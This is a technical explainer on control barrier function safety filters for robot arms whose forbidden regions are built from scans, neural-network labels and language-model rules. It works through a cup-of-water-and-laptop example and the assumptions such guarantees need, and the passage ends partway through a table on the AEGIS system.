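# Safety guarantees for robots whose constraints come from point clouds, semantic labels and language models

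## How a safety filter works and what it needs to know

A safety filter is a program that sits between a robot's controller and its motors. It checks each command against a set of constraints, lets the command through if it meets them, and otherwise substitutes the nearest command that does. Traditionally, an engineer writes those constraints for one machine in one known workspace. Some recent systems instead build them at run time from a 3D scan of the scene, a neural network's labels for the objects in it, and rules that a language model infers from those labels. Any safety guarantee for such a robot depends on how wrong the scan, the labels and the rules can be.

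A robot arm is carrying a cup of water across a table with a laptop on it. A learned policy proposes the arm's motions, and the shortest path runs over the keyboard. The cup would touch nothing, but most people would still call the path unsafe because a spill would ruin the laptop. The same path would be fine if the arm held a dry sponge. Keeping the water away from the laptop is a semantic constraint, which means it depends on what the objects are as well as where they are. The example comes from *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* by Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who built what they believe is the first filter with formal guarantees for such constraints.

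### The learned controller

The policy in the example could be a diffusion policy, a neural network that starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a sequence of robot actions suited to the current camera images. *Diffusion Policy* (2023) introduced this design. The policy could also be a vision-language-action model, a neural network that maps camera images and an instruction ("take the cup to the sink") directly to robot actions. Developers usually make one by fine-tuning a pretrained vision-language model to output actions instead of text. π0.5, a 2025 model of this type, is still a common starting point, according to *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026).

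Diffusion policies and vision-language-action models both learn from demonstrations, and neither contains a hard limit on what it may command. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) write in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* that diffusion policies cannot guarantee safe behaviour and need an external mechanism for it. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *VLPSA* about vision-language-action models, which receive images, an instruction and the robot's joint state but no map of free space. In their experiments on a real arm, the policy produced 16 actions at a time, ten times a second, while the filter ran 150 times a second. A filter running at that rate can respond to a hand that enters the scene between two policy outputs.

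The filter treats the policy as a black box, so Brunke and colleagues could run theirs on a human operator's commands and on diffusion policies without changing the method. The proof below does not use the network's weights or training data, which makes filters attractive to engineers for controllers that nobody can analyse. However, the guarantee depends entirely on the constraints.

### The barrier condition

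Write x for the robot's state and u for the command. The standard model of the motion is

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u,

where f describes how the state drifts on its own and g how the command acts on it. The safe set is the set of states that the constraints allow. A function h describes it: h(x) is positive inside the set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The goal is forward invariance, the property that a system which starts in a set stays in it.

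Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, call h a control barrier function if at every state some available command achieves

dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x)),

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. On the boundary h is zero, so the right-hand side is zero and h may not fall any further. Nagumo proved in the 1940s that this boundary condition is necessary and sufficient for invariance, provided that the slope of h does not vanish there. Inside the set h may fall, and it may fall faster the larger it is. Some earlier barrier methods demanded that h never decrease anywhere. Under that rule the cup could never come closer to the laptop than it had started, even with half a metre to spare.

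Ames and colleagues show that the weaker condition still guarantees safety, because any sufficiently smooth controller that always meets it keeps the set forward invariant. They also prove a converse, that if some controller can keep a closed and bounded safe set invariant, then h meets the definition on that set.

To pick a command, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at every time step. With u₀ for the command that the policy proposed, it finds the u that

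minimises ‖u − u₀‖² subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

The left side of the constraint is dh/dt written out. The objective is quadratic in u and the constraint is linear in u, so this is a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attached a filter to a vision-language-action model, and the safety step took 0.356 milliseconds, about one forty-seventh of the time the model needed to produce an action.

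### The cup in one dimension

Let the cup move along a line towards the forbidden region, which here is the column of space above the laptop. Let d be the distance from the cup to the edge of that column, and set h = d. The command is the velocity, with v for the speed towards the laptop, so dd/dt = −v. Choose α(d) = 2d per second. The barrier condition becomes

v ≤ 2d.

At d = 0.10 m, the arm may approach at no more than 0.20 m/s. The limit falls to 0.10 m/s at 0.05 m, 0.02 m/s at 0.01 m, and zero at the edge. When the arm is at 0.10 m, the filter passes on a policy command of 0.15 m/s unchanged but reduces a command of 0.50 m/s to 0.20 m/s.

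The proof that the cup never crosses takes two lines. Multiply d by e^(2t) and differentiate: the result is e^(2t) times (dd/dt + 2d), and the barrier condition makes that bracket non-negative. So the product never falls, and

d(t) ≥ d(0)·e^(−2t).

If the cup starts 0.10 m away, it is still at least 1.35 cm away after one second and at least 1.8 mm away after two, however aggressive the policy's commands are. This lower bound keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

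The same inequality also applies when the cup starts inside the column. At d = −0.02 m, it requires dd/dt ≥ 0.04 m/s, so the arm has to back out at 4 cm/s or more. Ames and colleagues consider this a practical advantage because noise and modelling errors sometimes push real robots across the boundary.

The number 2 is a design choice. Hu and colleagues use 10, which in this example would allow 1 m/s at a distance of 0.10 m. In theory, every positive value gives the same invariance, but a large value leaves a real arm less time to make up for a delay or a late reading.

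In more than one dimension, the filter limits only motion towards the boundary. Suppose the policy proposes 0.50 m/s towards the column and 0.30 m/s along its edge, again from 0.10 m. The filter cuts the 0.50 to 0.20 and leaves the 0.30 unchanged, so the cup slides along the edge of the forbidden region. This can move the arm to positions that were not in the policy's training data, and Hu and colleagues report that the policy may then behave erratically and fail the task. Römer and colleagues avoid this with a filter that brakes along the policy's planned path and checks the motion by computing every state the robot and the people around it could reach. They report task success up to 68% better than with reactive methods such as control barrier functions. The proof of invariance holds whether or not the cup is delivered, because it covers only staying out of the column.

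### What the proof takes as given

The two-line proof uses the true distance d, but a robot has only an estimate. In *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020) point out that much of the work on these filters assumes perfect access to the state. If a badly calibrated camera places the cup 3 cm farther from the laptop than it is, the filter lets the estimated distance shrink towards zero. The real cup then ends up almost 3 cm inside the column, and the program never reports a violation.

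The filter also needs the shape of the forbidden region. Hu and colleagues fit one ellipsoid to the obstacle and another to the gripper. Their theorem assumes the enclosure condition, which requires each fitted shape to strictly contain the whole object. Their software can violate this condition because it discards the 20% of points farthest from the obstacle's centre to remove stray measurements. They list overly aggressive filtering of points among the causes of the collisions they still observed.

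The filter also needs a model of how the arm moves. In the example, the command is a velocity and the arm reaches it immediately, but real motors produce torque. If u were an acceleration, dh/dt would not contain u, so whether the condition as written held would not depend on the command. Ames and colleagues describe an extension that constrains higher derivatives of h. Brunke and colleagues and Wilkinson and colleagues take the simpler approach of treating joint velocity as the command and relying on a lower-level controller to track it. An arm that follows the limit v = 2d has to slow down at a rate of 4d, which is 0.4 m/s² at 0.10 m. The guarantee does not apply to an arm that cannot brake that hard while carrying a full cup.

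Small errors in the motion weaken the guarantee but don't remove it, though. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a relaxed version of the safe set stays invariant under disturbances. In the example, a steady push of 0.02 m/s towards the laptop changes the condition to dd/dt ≥ −2d − 0.02, so the cup can settle at most 1 cm inside the column. Someone who knows the size of the push can allow for this error in advance.

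Finally, the quadratic program must have a solution. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies how it can have none when the safety constraints conflict with the motors' limits. Suppose a person slides the laptop towards the cup at 0.5 m/s when the gap is 5 cm. The condition then requires the cup to retreat at 0.4 m/s or more, which an arm with a top speed of 0.3 m/s cannot do. Programmers often add a slack variable, which allows a constraint to be violated at a high penalty, so that the program always has a solution. If the program violates the safety constraint, the proof does not cover that step.

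### Where the forbidden region comes from

Software has to construct the forbidden region from sensor data when a robot arm works in a kitchen, whereas an engineer measures it once for a robot in a cage.

The raw data is a point cloud, a set of 3D points measured on visible surfaces by a depth camera or laser scanner. A depth camera records the distance to the nearest surface at each pixel. Combining that distance with the pixel's position, the properties of the lens and the location of the camera gives one point in the room. The cloud has no points on surfaces the camera couldn't see, so the back of the laptop's lid may be missing.

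A point cloud by itself does not show where the laptop ends and the table begins. To separate them, a neural network segments the camera image into regions, ideally one for each object, and the software uses these regions to assign the points to objects.

Each group of points then gets a semantic label, the name that a perception model gives to the object, such as "laptop". Plain collision avoidance doesn't need labels, since a cup should not hit anything. But keeping the cup out of the column of air above the keyboard does require them, because a depth sensor returns no points from empty air.

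A generated rule, which a language model or vision-language model proposes from labels or images, turns the label into a constraint. If the arm holds a cup of water and a laptop is on the table, the model might label the position "above" the laptop as unsafe. The software then extends the laptop's points upwards to form a column and gives the filter a function h for that column.

The result is a constructed safe set, which consists of the states that are safe according to the robot's map, labels and rules. The true safe set consists of the states that are safe in the real scene. The filter keeps the robot inside the constructed set, which protects the real laptop only as long as that set lies within the true one. If points are missing, the column is too narrow. If the perception model labels the laptop "tray", or the language model's output omits spills, there is no column, and the filter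 lets the cup pass over the keyboard even though it enforces the remaining constraints correctly.

### Three kinds of claim

Papers on these systems use the word "safe" for claims of quite different strength.

Under a worst-case guarantee, the cup never enters the column in any run where every error stays within its stated bound. The theorem of Hu and colleagues is a strict case whose premises are accurate perception and full enclosure. Such a theorem doesn't establish how often its premises hold.

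A probabilistic guarantee limits how often failures occur. For example, it might state that the margin around the laptop's points contains the whole laptop in at least 95% of scenes drawn from the same source as the test data. Conformal prediction, which sizes an error margin from held-out examples, produces guarantees of this form. They also assume that new scenes resemble the held-out examples in the statistical sense the method requires.

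A filter's observed success rate is the share of test episodes in which the robot avoids all collisions. In 1,600 simulated episodes, the filter built by Hu and colleagues raised this rate from 18.7% to 77.9% when the gripper could only shift position, and from 17.1% to 68.9% when it could also rotate. Wilkinson and colleagues built a filter that covers the whole arm and the object it holds. On the same benchmark with a revised test procedure, their filter raised the rate from 23.1% to 91.2%, while the filter from Hu and colleagues reached 73.0%.

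Neither result contradicts the theorems. Hu and colleagues trace their remaining collisions to misidentified obstacles, poor localisation, underestimated shapes, and parts of the arm that their constraint does not cover. Wilkinson and colleagues cite obstacles that no sensor detected, objects that slipped in the gripper, and simulator contacts that disrupted the tracking of velocity commands. In each case, either a premise failed or the theorem did not cover the collision. The gap between the guarantee and 68.9% roughly measures how often this happens in a cluttered scene.

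Brunke and colleagues recorded no violations in 40 teleoperated runs with their filter on. Even if those runs had been independent draws from the conditions of later use, they would rule out, at 95% confidence, only violation rates above about 7%. They were five runs for each of eight combinations of scene and held object, so the 7% bound is optimistic. The researchers also counted only violations of the constraints their system had built, so a laptop mislabeled as a tray would not have shown up in the count.

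## How a scanned scene becomes a set of constraints

Before the arm moves, Brunke and colleagues take 50 to 200 images of the scene with a camera that records colour and depth. The software derives the forbidden region above the laptop from these images, a fixed list of object names and a language model's answers to short questions.

### One point cloud and one name for each object

The software first estimates where the camera was for each image. The Segment Anything network then divides each image into regions, and CLIP, a network trained on pictures with captions, turns each region into an embedding, which is a long list of numbers. Similar things get similar lists. The software also uses the depth values to turn each region into a small point cloud.

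The laptop appears in many of the images, so the software has to identify which regions show the same object. It compares the positions and embeddings of regions from different images and merges the ones that agree. Merging many views fills in surfaces that a single view misses, such as the back of the lid, but the cloud still has no points on the laptop's underside.

The software names the object using CLIP, which can embed words as well as pictures. It embeds every category name in ScanNet200, a data set of indoor scenes, and computes the cosine similarity between each name's embedding and the object's. The name with the highest similarity becomes the semantic label, so even an object whose category isn't on the list gets a name from it.

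### Questions for the language model

Each prompt to the language model (GPT-4o in the experiments) contains a few worked examples, a short description of the scene, the object in the gripper and one object from the map. The model has to decide whether a given position of the held object relative to the other one is unsafe, whether the arm should approach the other object with caution, and whether the gripper may rotate freely. For the cup and the laptop, the answers are:

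- unsafe position: (laptop, above)
- behaviour: (laptop, caution)
- gripper: constrained rotation

The software covers 12 positions, including "above", "under" and "around". It queries the language model several times about each one and takes the majority answer. One test scene had a cup and 16 other objects, which required 16 × 12 = 192 questions about positions, 16 about caution and one about rotation, or 209 in total before repeats. A single prompt for all the rules would need fewer queries, but separate questions were more accurate on the researchers' own benchmark. The separate questions recovered 99% of the reference rules, although only 60% of the rules they produced were correct.

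*Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation* (Lee, Guo and Kavraki, 2026) reports a median of 2.11 seconds for one query about a pair of objects in a related system. At that speed, 209 questions asked one after another would take over seven minutes. But the answers depend only on the held object and the scene, so the software can collect and store them before the arm moves.

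The language model chooses from a small set of options whose geometry engineers wrote. It cannot, for example, add a rule about a cup "blocking" something. Brunke and colleagues list such spatial verbs as future work. *From Words to Safety* (2025) takes a similar approach for mobile robots. Its language module uses a user's free-form instruction to fill in predefined constraint templates, which a person can inspect.

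### From "above" to a column

To represent "above", the software copies the laptop's points and raises the copy until it is outside the arm's workspace. It then fits a superquadric, a closed surface that can range from an ellipsoid to nearly a box, to the original points and the copy together. The function that describes the surface is

g = ( (τ₁/a₁)^(2/ε₂) + (τ₂/a₂)^(2/ε₂) )^(ε₂/ε₁) + (τ₃/a₃)^(2/ε₁).

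Here τ₁, τ₂ and τ₃ are the gripper's coordinates along the superquadric's own axes, and a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the superquadric's half-lengths. The exponents ε₁ and ε₂ set how rounded the shape is. When both equal 1 it is an ellipsoid, and smaller values make it more like a box. Since g is below 1 inside the surface and above 1 outside, the control barrier function is h = g − 1.

Suppose the column above the laptop is 34 cm wide and both exponents are 0.5. If the cup approaches the middle of one side, halfway up the column, two of the terms vanish and

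h = (τ₁/0.17)⁴ − 1.

At 10 cm from the edge, τ₁ is 0.27 m and h is 5.36. At 1 cm, h is 0.26. This h rises steeply as the cup moves away, and it has no unit, unlike the h in the one-dimensional example, which is a distance.

One superquadric fits an open laptop poorly, so Brunke and colleagues fit one to the keyboard and another to the screen. For the fitting they cite *Robust and Accurate Superquadric Recovery* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2021), which treats every point as either a noisy measurement of the surface or an outlier and looks for the surface that makes the measured points most probable. That surface usually runs through the middle of the noise, with some points outside it, so a good fit does not guarantee that the surface encloses the object. The formula also tests only one point, the gripper's position, and does not include the cup's width. Unless an engineer enlarges the column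 by the cup's radius, the rim can hang over the keyboard while h is still positive.

The column also continues through anything above the laptop. A shelf over the laptop would catch a spill, but the filter still keeps the cup out of the air above the shelf. This mistake reduces the robot's usable space but doesn't put the laptop at risk. Lee and colleagues avoid it by measuring the shortest path through free air between the laptop and the cup. In their test, a table over the laptop lengthened that path from 0.230 m to 0.395 m, and the computed risk fell to about three millionths of its unshielded value. But they add this risk to the planner's objective instead of imposing a hard limit, so the planner can accept some risk in exchange for a shorter route.

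### Caution lowers α

The answer "caution" leaves the column unchanged but multiplies α, the function that limits how fast h may fall, by a factor between 0 and 1. In one demonstration, Brunke and colleagues used α(h) = h² for normal motion and α(h) = h²/4 for cautious motion. They set the caution level by hand in that test to compare the two kinds of motion under the same constraint.

With the column above, the normal setting lets the cup approach at up to 0.31 m/s when it is 10 cm away, and the cautious setting lets it approach at up to 0.076 m/s. At 1 cm, the limits are 2.4 mm/s and 0.6 mm/s. The cup can't enter the column under either setting, but the cautious setting leaves more room for a late correction. If the cup starts 10 cm away and the policy moves it towards the laptop as fast as the filter permits, the gap after one second is 2.8 cm under the normal setting and 5.9 cm under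 the cautious one.

Caution has a narrower meaning here than in everyday use. An arm holding a knife may still swing it quickly through open space or along the edge of a forbidden region.

The language model makes this choice once, for a static scene. *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) instead uses a vision-language model to reassess the camera view while a mobile robot drives. The control loop keeps using the last valid estimate, and a cap based on distance and speed stops a wrong or late estimate from making the robot too aggressive.

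### Constrained rotation is a preference

A cup can also spill without going anywhere near the laptop, if the gripper tilts. Let e be the rotation that would bring the gripper back to its orientation at pick-up, and ψ the rotation that a command would produce in the next time step. Brunke and colleagues first write the rule as a hard constraint, which keeps e − ψ, the error left after that step, within fixed tolerances. Their implementation replaces it with a penalty in the filter's objective,

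w₁‖e − ψ‖² + w₂‖ψ‖².

The first term pulls the gripper back to its original orientation, and the second discourages fast rotation. The researchers made the change because a hard limit on rotation can conflict with the other constraints, for instance when the arm has to turn its wrist to get around the column. The quadratic program may then have no solution.

The drawback is that the filter forbids no angle. It weighs rotation against departure from the policy's command, so a strong enough command still tilts the cup. Suppose a single joint turns the gripper, the time step is 1/45 s and the weight w₁ is 90, a value chosen for illustration. If the policy keeps commanding a rotation of 20° per second, the gripper comes to rest at a tilt of 10°, where the penalty balances the command. At 40° per second, it rests at 20°. A larger weight reduces the tilt, but no finite weight eliminates it.

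With the penalty active for the cup of water, the gripper's median angular speed was 75.39% lower than with the dry sponge, but not zero. An earlier version of the paper called this setting "rotation locked", which was too strong because a penalty discourages rotation without ruling it out.

### The full program

The command u is now a list of seven joint velocities, one for each joint of the arm, and q is the list of joint angles. At every time step, the filter looks for the allowed u that

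minimises ‖u − u_cmd‖² + w₁‖e − ψ‖² + w₂‖ψ‖²

subject to

dh_sem/dt ≥ −α_sem(h_sem)

dh_env/dt ≥ −α_env(h_env)

dh_self/dt ≥ −α_self(h_self)

dh_lim/dt ≥ −α_lim(h_lim).

Each line stands for a group of constraints. The semantic group contains the column above the laptop and any other forbidden positions. The environment group prevents collisions with objects, using unstretched superquadrics that the software fits to the objects' points. "Caution" can lower α in both groups. To keep the arm from hitting itself, Brunke and colleagues place spheres along its body. *Safety-Critical Manipulation for Collision-Free Food Preparation* (Singletary, Guffey and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar method for a robot arm in a real cooking environment. The last group enforces the limits on joint angles and speeds.

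The column constrains the gripper's position, but the program solves for joint velocities. The Jacobian matrix J(q) converts joint velocities into gripper velocity, so when the joints move at u, the gripper moves at J(q)u. The rate of change of h is therefore ∇h·J(q)u, which is linear in u, so the problem remains a quadratic program. The arm's filter solved it 45 times a second.

Suppose the policy sends the cup towards the column at 0.50 m/s from 10 cm away. The software converts this into joint velocities u_cmd. At this position h is 5.36 and changes by 94 per metre, so the command would make h fall at 47 per second. The cautious setting allows only 7.2 per second. The program therefore finds the joint velocities closest to u_cmd that bring the approach speed down to 0.076 m/s, satisfy the other constraints and do not rotate the gripper much. About 22 milliseconds later, it repeats the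 calculation from the new position.

The objective measures changes in the joint velocities rather than in the gripper's velocity, so a correction can also alter the cup's sideways motion, which stayed the same in the simpler example.

In the scene with 17 objects, a simple motion controller with no safety constraints moved the dry sponge across the table and then moved the cup back. The sponge passed over the laptop with the gripper free to rotate. Brunke and colleagues show the cup going slowly around the laptop to the other side of the table. Once the arm put the cup down, the semantic constraints switched off.

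### Forty trajectories for each method

In the main experiment, which used a human operator, Brunke and colleagues recorded 40 trajectories each with no filter, a geometric filter that lacked only the semantic constraints, and the full semantic filter. The table gives the average share of time steps in which the arm violated at least one semantic or geometric constraint.

| Scene | Held object | No filter | Geometric filter | Semantic filter |
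|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Dry sponge | 11.06% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Books | Cup of water | 70.37% | 64.98% | 0.00% |
| Laptop and books | Nothing | 36.29% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Laptop and books | Lit candle | 65.21% | 51.33% | 0.00% |
| Laptop and books | Cup of water | 59.40% | 41.90% | 0.00% |
| Balloons and paper towel | Cup of water | 28.07% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Balloons and paper towel | Lit candle | 50.33% | 49.89% | 0.00% |
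| Balloons and paper towel | Knife | 49.07% | 30.85% | 0.00% |

The geometric filter prevented collisions in every row. The violations left in its column are time the arm spent in places where nothing would collide but a generated rule applied. With the candle near the balloons, nearly all the violations were of this kind. The averages are rough because each comes from five trajectories. For the cup in the laptop scene, the standard deviation was 12 percentage points without a filter and 25 with the geometric one.

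The 0.00% in the last column shows that the control part of the system worked. The quadratic program's commands kept the arm outside every forbidden region, and the motors followed them closely enough. But all three columns count violations of the system's own generated rules, so the entry would still be 0.00% if the language model had left out (laptop, above). An unnecessary rule can raise the figures in the other two columns, because harmless motion then counts as a violation, and this may account for some of the 59.40%.

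For each of three simulated household scenes, Lee and colleagues defined a human reference for where the risk lay and hid it from the planner. Because this reference is independent of the system, it can reveal risk that the system's own map omits. In the laptop scene, their method lowered the average risk along the path from 0.580 to 0.408 and the maximum from 0.999 to 0.691. These figures are not comparable with violation rates, and the reference region extended widely around the laptop.

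### Learned policies in a kitchen

Brunke and colleagues also trained diffusion policies for five transport tasks in a real kitchen, each with a hazard that a collision check would miss. The forbidden combinations were a metal cup inside a microwave, a plastic box on a stove, a pressurised spray can on a stove, a bottle of water near an egg, and a fork near a power strip. They ran each task five times and report that the semantic filter prevented the unsafe actions. They also compare the values of h under the semantic and geometric filters. As in the tabletop runs, h comes from the generated rules.

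Values of h do not show whether the policies still finished their tasks. Later experiments by Römer and colleagues, from the same laboratory, give reason to doubt that they did. In simulation, diffusion policies completed 4% of their tasks with a control barrier function filter and 69% to 72% with the braking filter. In a sorting task on a real arm, the figures were 43% and 80%. The obstacles in those tests moved, unlike the objects in the kitchen, so the drop in task completion could be smaller in the kitchen.

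The training data lacks the filter's detours because, as Römer and colleagues note, people usually record demonstrations without a filter. Demonstrations recorded with the filter on would include the detours, and a policy trained on them might cope better when the filter intervenes. Brunke and colleagues suggest only that such data could be of higher quality. In their kitchen study, human operators moved a bottle by remote control. They completed 132 tasks an hour with the filter on and violated constraints 0% of the time, compared with 120 tasks an hour and 5% of the time with it off.

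### The claim and its setting

The system formally guarantees forward invariance of the semantic safe set, a constructed set that contains only positions. The guarantee does not cover the penalty on rotation.

Brunke and colleagues assume that they can control the joint velocities directly and that they know the shapes of the robot and the held object. The camera maps the environment, so they don't need to know it in advance. In the experiments, only the robot moves objects in the scene, and the researchers leave dynamic environments to future work. If a person slides the laptop 20 cm to the left after the scan, the column does not move with it.

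Invariance applies only if the robot starts inside the safe set. This matters more here than in a robot cage, because the semantic constraints switch on when the gripper closes on the cup. If the cup is then standing in the space around the laptop that the language model has marked as unsafe, h is negative from the start and invariance does not apply. The barrier condition can still drive the cup out, but caution slows it, and a caution factor of one quarter would cut the retreat in the earlier example from 4 cm/s to 1 cm/s. The function h² from the demonstration is suitable only for positive h. When h is negative, α must also be negative, for example −h², because otherwise the condition would let the cup move further into the unsafe region.

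## What the guarantee covers and what it assumes

The barrier proof shows that the robot stays in the constructed safe set C. This guarantees safety in the real room only if every state in C is also in the true safe set S, written C ⊆ S.

The same requirement appears in work on mobile robots. *Online Synthesis of Control Barrier Functions with Local Occupancy Grid Maps* (2025) looks for a safe set that lies within the free space around the robot and is forward invariant. *Certifiably-Correct Mapping for Safe Navigation Despite Odometry Drift* (2025) addresses one way the safe set can extend outside the free space. A robot that estimates its position by adding up its own movements accumulates error, and its map can then show free space where there is an obstacle. A robot arm on a fixed base doesn't have this problem while it works. But Brunke and colleagues estimate the camera's position from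 images and motion sensors during the scan, so drift at that stage could also shift the laptop's points.

### The claims behind the inclusion

Each hazard in the room makes some states unsafe, and S is what remains once all of those states are gone. C is what remains once the software has removed the regions it knows about. So C ⊆ S holds exactly when the removed regions together cover every state that is really unsafe. Five claims are enough to establish this:

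1. The perception system has detected every object that could cause or suffer harm.
2. Each fitted shape encloses its object.
3. Each label is adequate, meaning that it leads to the rules the object needs.
4. The language model has proposed every rule that the scene needs.
5. The region for each rule covers every position in which the harm could happen.

A wrong label can still be adequate if it leads to the constraint the object needs. "Television" would be adequate for a laptop if the language model also forbids carrying water above televisions. "Tray" would be inadequate because the language model would probably allow the robot to carry water above a tray.

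The claim about geometry is easy to overlook because the column looks like a literal translation of "above". Suppose water slops out of a cup moving toward a keyboard at 0.3 m/s, 50 cm above the table. The water falls for about a third of a second and lands almost 10 cm further along. If the column rises straight up from the edge of the keyboard, water spilled just outside it can still land on the keyboard, even if the scan, the label and the rule are all correct.

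Together, the five claims are somewhat stronger than necessary, because one region can make up for a missing one. If the scan misses a phone lying on the keyboard, the laptop's column still keeps the water away from the phone. But an engineer can't count on such overlap in advance.

C ⊆ S does not help if the robot leaves C, so the guarantee also needs three claims about control:

6. The motors track the filter's commands.
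7. At every time step, some command satisfies all the constraints.
8. The filter updates its commands often enough.

The last claim is necessary because the barrier condition applies at every instant, while a computer holds each command for a short interval. In the one-dimensional cup example, Hu and colleagues' values give a limit of v = 10d and 20 commands a second. Each command can then close at most half of the remaining gap, so the cup never enters the column. At five commands a second, a cup that starts 10 cm away and moves at the limit of 1 m/s would travel 20 cm before the next command and end up 10 cm inside the column.

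Old data have a similar effect. If the filter runs 20 times a second but always uses the distance from one step earlier, a cup that starts 10 cm away and moves as fast as the filter allows reaches the edge after two steps and is 2.5 cm inside after three.

A finer map can take longer to update, which leaves the robot acting on older data. Wilkinson and colleagues divide a workspace 2.4 m on a side into small cells and compute h from the occupied ones. An update took 6.5 milliseconds on average with 3 cm cells and 262 milliseconds with 1 cm cells, long enough for a hand moving at 1 m/s to travel 26 cm. They reduced the update time to 8.5 milliseconds by using small cells only around the task and large ones elsewhere.

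### Which errors cost safety

An unnecessary constraint removes states from C, so C remains inside S, but the robot has less room to work in and may fail its task. A missing constraint adds states to C, some of which may lie outside S. This is a reason to prefer a language model that proposes too many rules over one that proposes too few. The prompts that Brunke and colleagues chose tend to produce too many, since they recovered nearly all the reference rules but also added many wrong ones.

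Filtering can substantially reduce task success. In one group of simulated tasks, the filter built by Wilkinson and colleagues lowered task success from 49.5% to 39.0% while raising the share of collision-free episodes from 26.8% to 94.2%. The share of episodes that were both successful and collision-free still rose, from 20.8% to 38.2%, because many of the unfiltered policy's successes had involved collisions.

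A wrong label can make the robot less safe when software uses it to remove a constraint. A robot has to touch the object it picks up, so that object can't count as an obstacle. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies the object from the policy's attention weights, the numbers that determine which parts of the image the network draws on. If it picks the wrong object, the software removes the constraint for a real obstacle. The software therefore exempts an object only when it scores clearly higher than the next candidate. Otherwise it treats everything as an obstacle, including the object the robot is supposed to grasp.

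### When constraints conflict

Developers cannot freely add rules as a precaution, because with several constraints the quadratic program may have no solution.

A velocity-controlled arm that is inside C, among stationary objects, can always satisfy its constraints by standing still if they are all barrier conditions. Standing still leaves every h unchanged, and a rate of zero satisfies dh/dt ≥ −α(h) whenever h is not negative. But a constraint can require the arm to move if an object is approaching, or if a rule takes effect when the arm is already in the region it forbids. An arm controlled through its acceleration has the further problem that it can't stop immediately.

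Suppose the gripper closes on a cup that stands between a laptop on its left and a ceramic plate on its right. The language model has forbidden the space around the laptop and, needlessly, the space around the plate. The cup is 2 cm inside the laptop's region and 3 cm inside the plate's. With α(d) = 2d, the laptop rule requires the cup to move right at 4 cm/s or more, and the plate rule requires it to move left at 6 cm/s or more, so no velocity satisfies both. Without the plate rule, the filter would have moved the cup away from the laptop.

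The software then needs a fallback. The filter built by Park and colleagues makes an emergency stop, with no translation or rotation. Stopping is sensible if the danger lies in moving, but here it leaves the water next to the laptop, so an unnecessary rule can make the robot less safe.

*Trust-based Rate-Tunable Control Barrier Functions for Non-Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) notes that there may be no command that satisfies several constraints at once, even when commands are unlimited and the robot is far from every constraint's boundary. *Learning Feasibility Constraints for Control Barrier Functions* (2023) points out that tight motor limits make this problem worse.

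Checking each constraint separately doesn't show that a robot can satisfy all of them at once. Mousavi and colleagues give an exact test for a single constraint of a particular form in a linear system, but they note that constraints that each pass the test may not be feasible together. Some families of constraints do have joint guarantees. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) proves, under stated conditions, that some command always satisfies an upper and a lower limit on each of several quantities at once. An engineer with a fixed list of constraints can check such conditions before the robot runs. A semantic filter gets a new list with every scene and every held object, so its software would have to check the conditions after the constraints arrive and before the arm moves.

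### When the map changes

The invariance proof assumes that h changes continuously along the robot's path and shows that it can't pass through zero. The condition can allow for a smoothly moving obstacle, as in the filter built by Wilkinson and colleagues, by including the rate at which the obstacle's motion changes h. But a map update replaces h with another function at once, so its value can jump. *Time-Varying Soft-Maximum Barrier Functions for Safety in Unmapped and Dynamic Environments* (2024) describes these jumps as a typical result of new sensor data and a problem for forward invariance.

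Suppose the cup is 2 cm outside the column when a new image reveals the far edge of the laptop, and the column grows by 5 cm towards the cup. The cup is now 3 cm inside, even though the robot satisfied the constraint from the old map. No command could have kept h positive through the update. The barrier condition then only brings the cup back gradually. With α(d) = 2d, the cup must retreat at 6 cm/s or more at first, and it may still be 4 mm inside after one second.

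The new image in this example revealed that the old C was not inside S, so the cup was already in danger before the update. An update can also put the robot outside C when nothing was wrong. As the position estimate becomes less certain, the method in *Certifiably-Correct Mapping* shrinks the region that its map counts as free, which keeps the map correct despite drift. The boundary can therefore move over a robot that is standing still. Picking up an object has a similar effect, because a filter that protects the held object starts with that object touching the table.

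A safety margin absorbs small updates. *Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets* (2026) represents possible objects as a cloud of weighted particles and limits the total weight in the region where a collision would occur. If the accepted risk is τ and the filter works to a stricter level τ − ε, the robot stays within the accepted risk as long as an update adds no more than

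ln(1 + ε/(1 − τ))

to that weight. For an accepted risk of 5% and a working level of 2%, this comes to about 0.03. An object that turns up in the region with near certainty would normally add about 1. The margin thus covers refinements of what the robot already knew, and the paper accepts that a command can't in general make up for the sudden appearance of an unseen object.

### AEGIS

Hu and colleagues published AEGIS, a barrier-function layer for vision-language-action models, in December 2025. It is a good test of the list of claims because its Theorem 1 states its assumptions explicitly: "accurate safety assessment, precise point cloud filtering, and complete obstacle representation". These assumptions must ensure that the enclosure condition holds for both the obstacle and the end-effector, the gripper assembly at the end of the arm. If they do, the theorem guarantees that the two will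 not collide.

The proof has two parts. First, if the two ellipsoids start apart, the barrier condition keeps them from ever overlapping. Second, each real body lies inside its own ellipsoid, so the bodies can't touch either. This second part is a set-inclusion argument for a single obstacle, and it depends entirely on how AEGIS obtains the obstacle's ellipsoid.

| Step | What AEGIS does | How the step can break an assumption |
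|---|---|---|
| Name | A vision-language model reads the instruction and an image and names the one most critical obstacle | It names the wrong object, or a second object is also in the way |
| Locate | A detector searches the image for that name, and the software keeps the box with the highest confidence | The box surrounds a different object |
| Measure | Two depth cameras supply 3D points for the contents of the box | Neither camera sees part of the surface |
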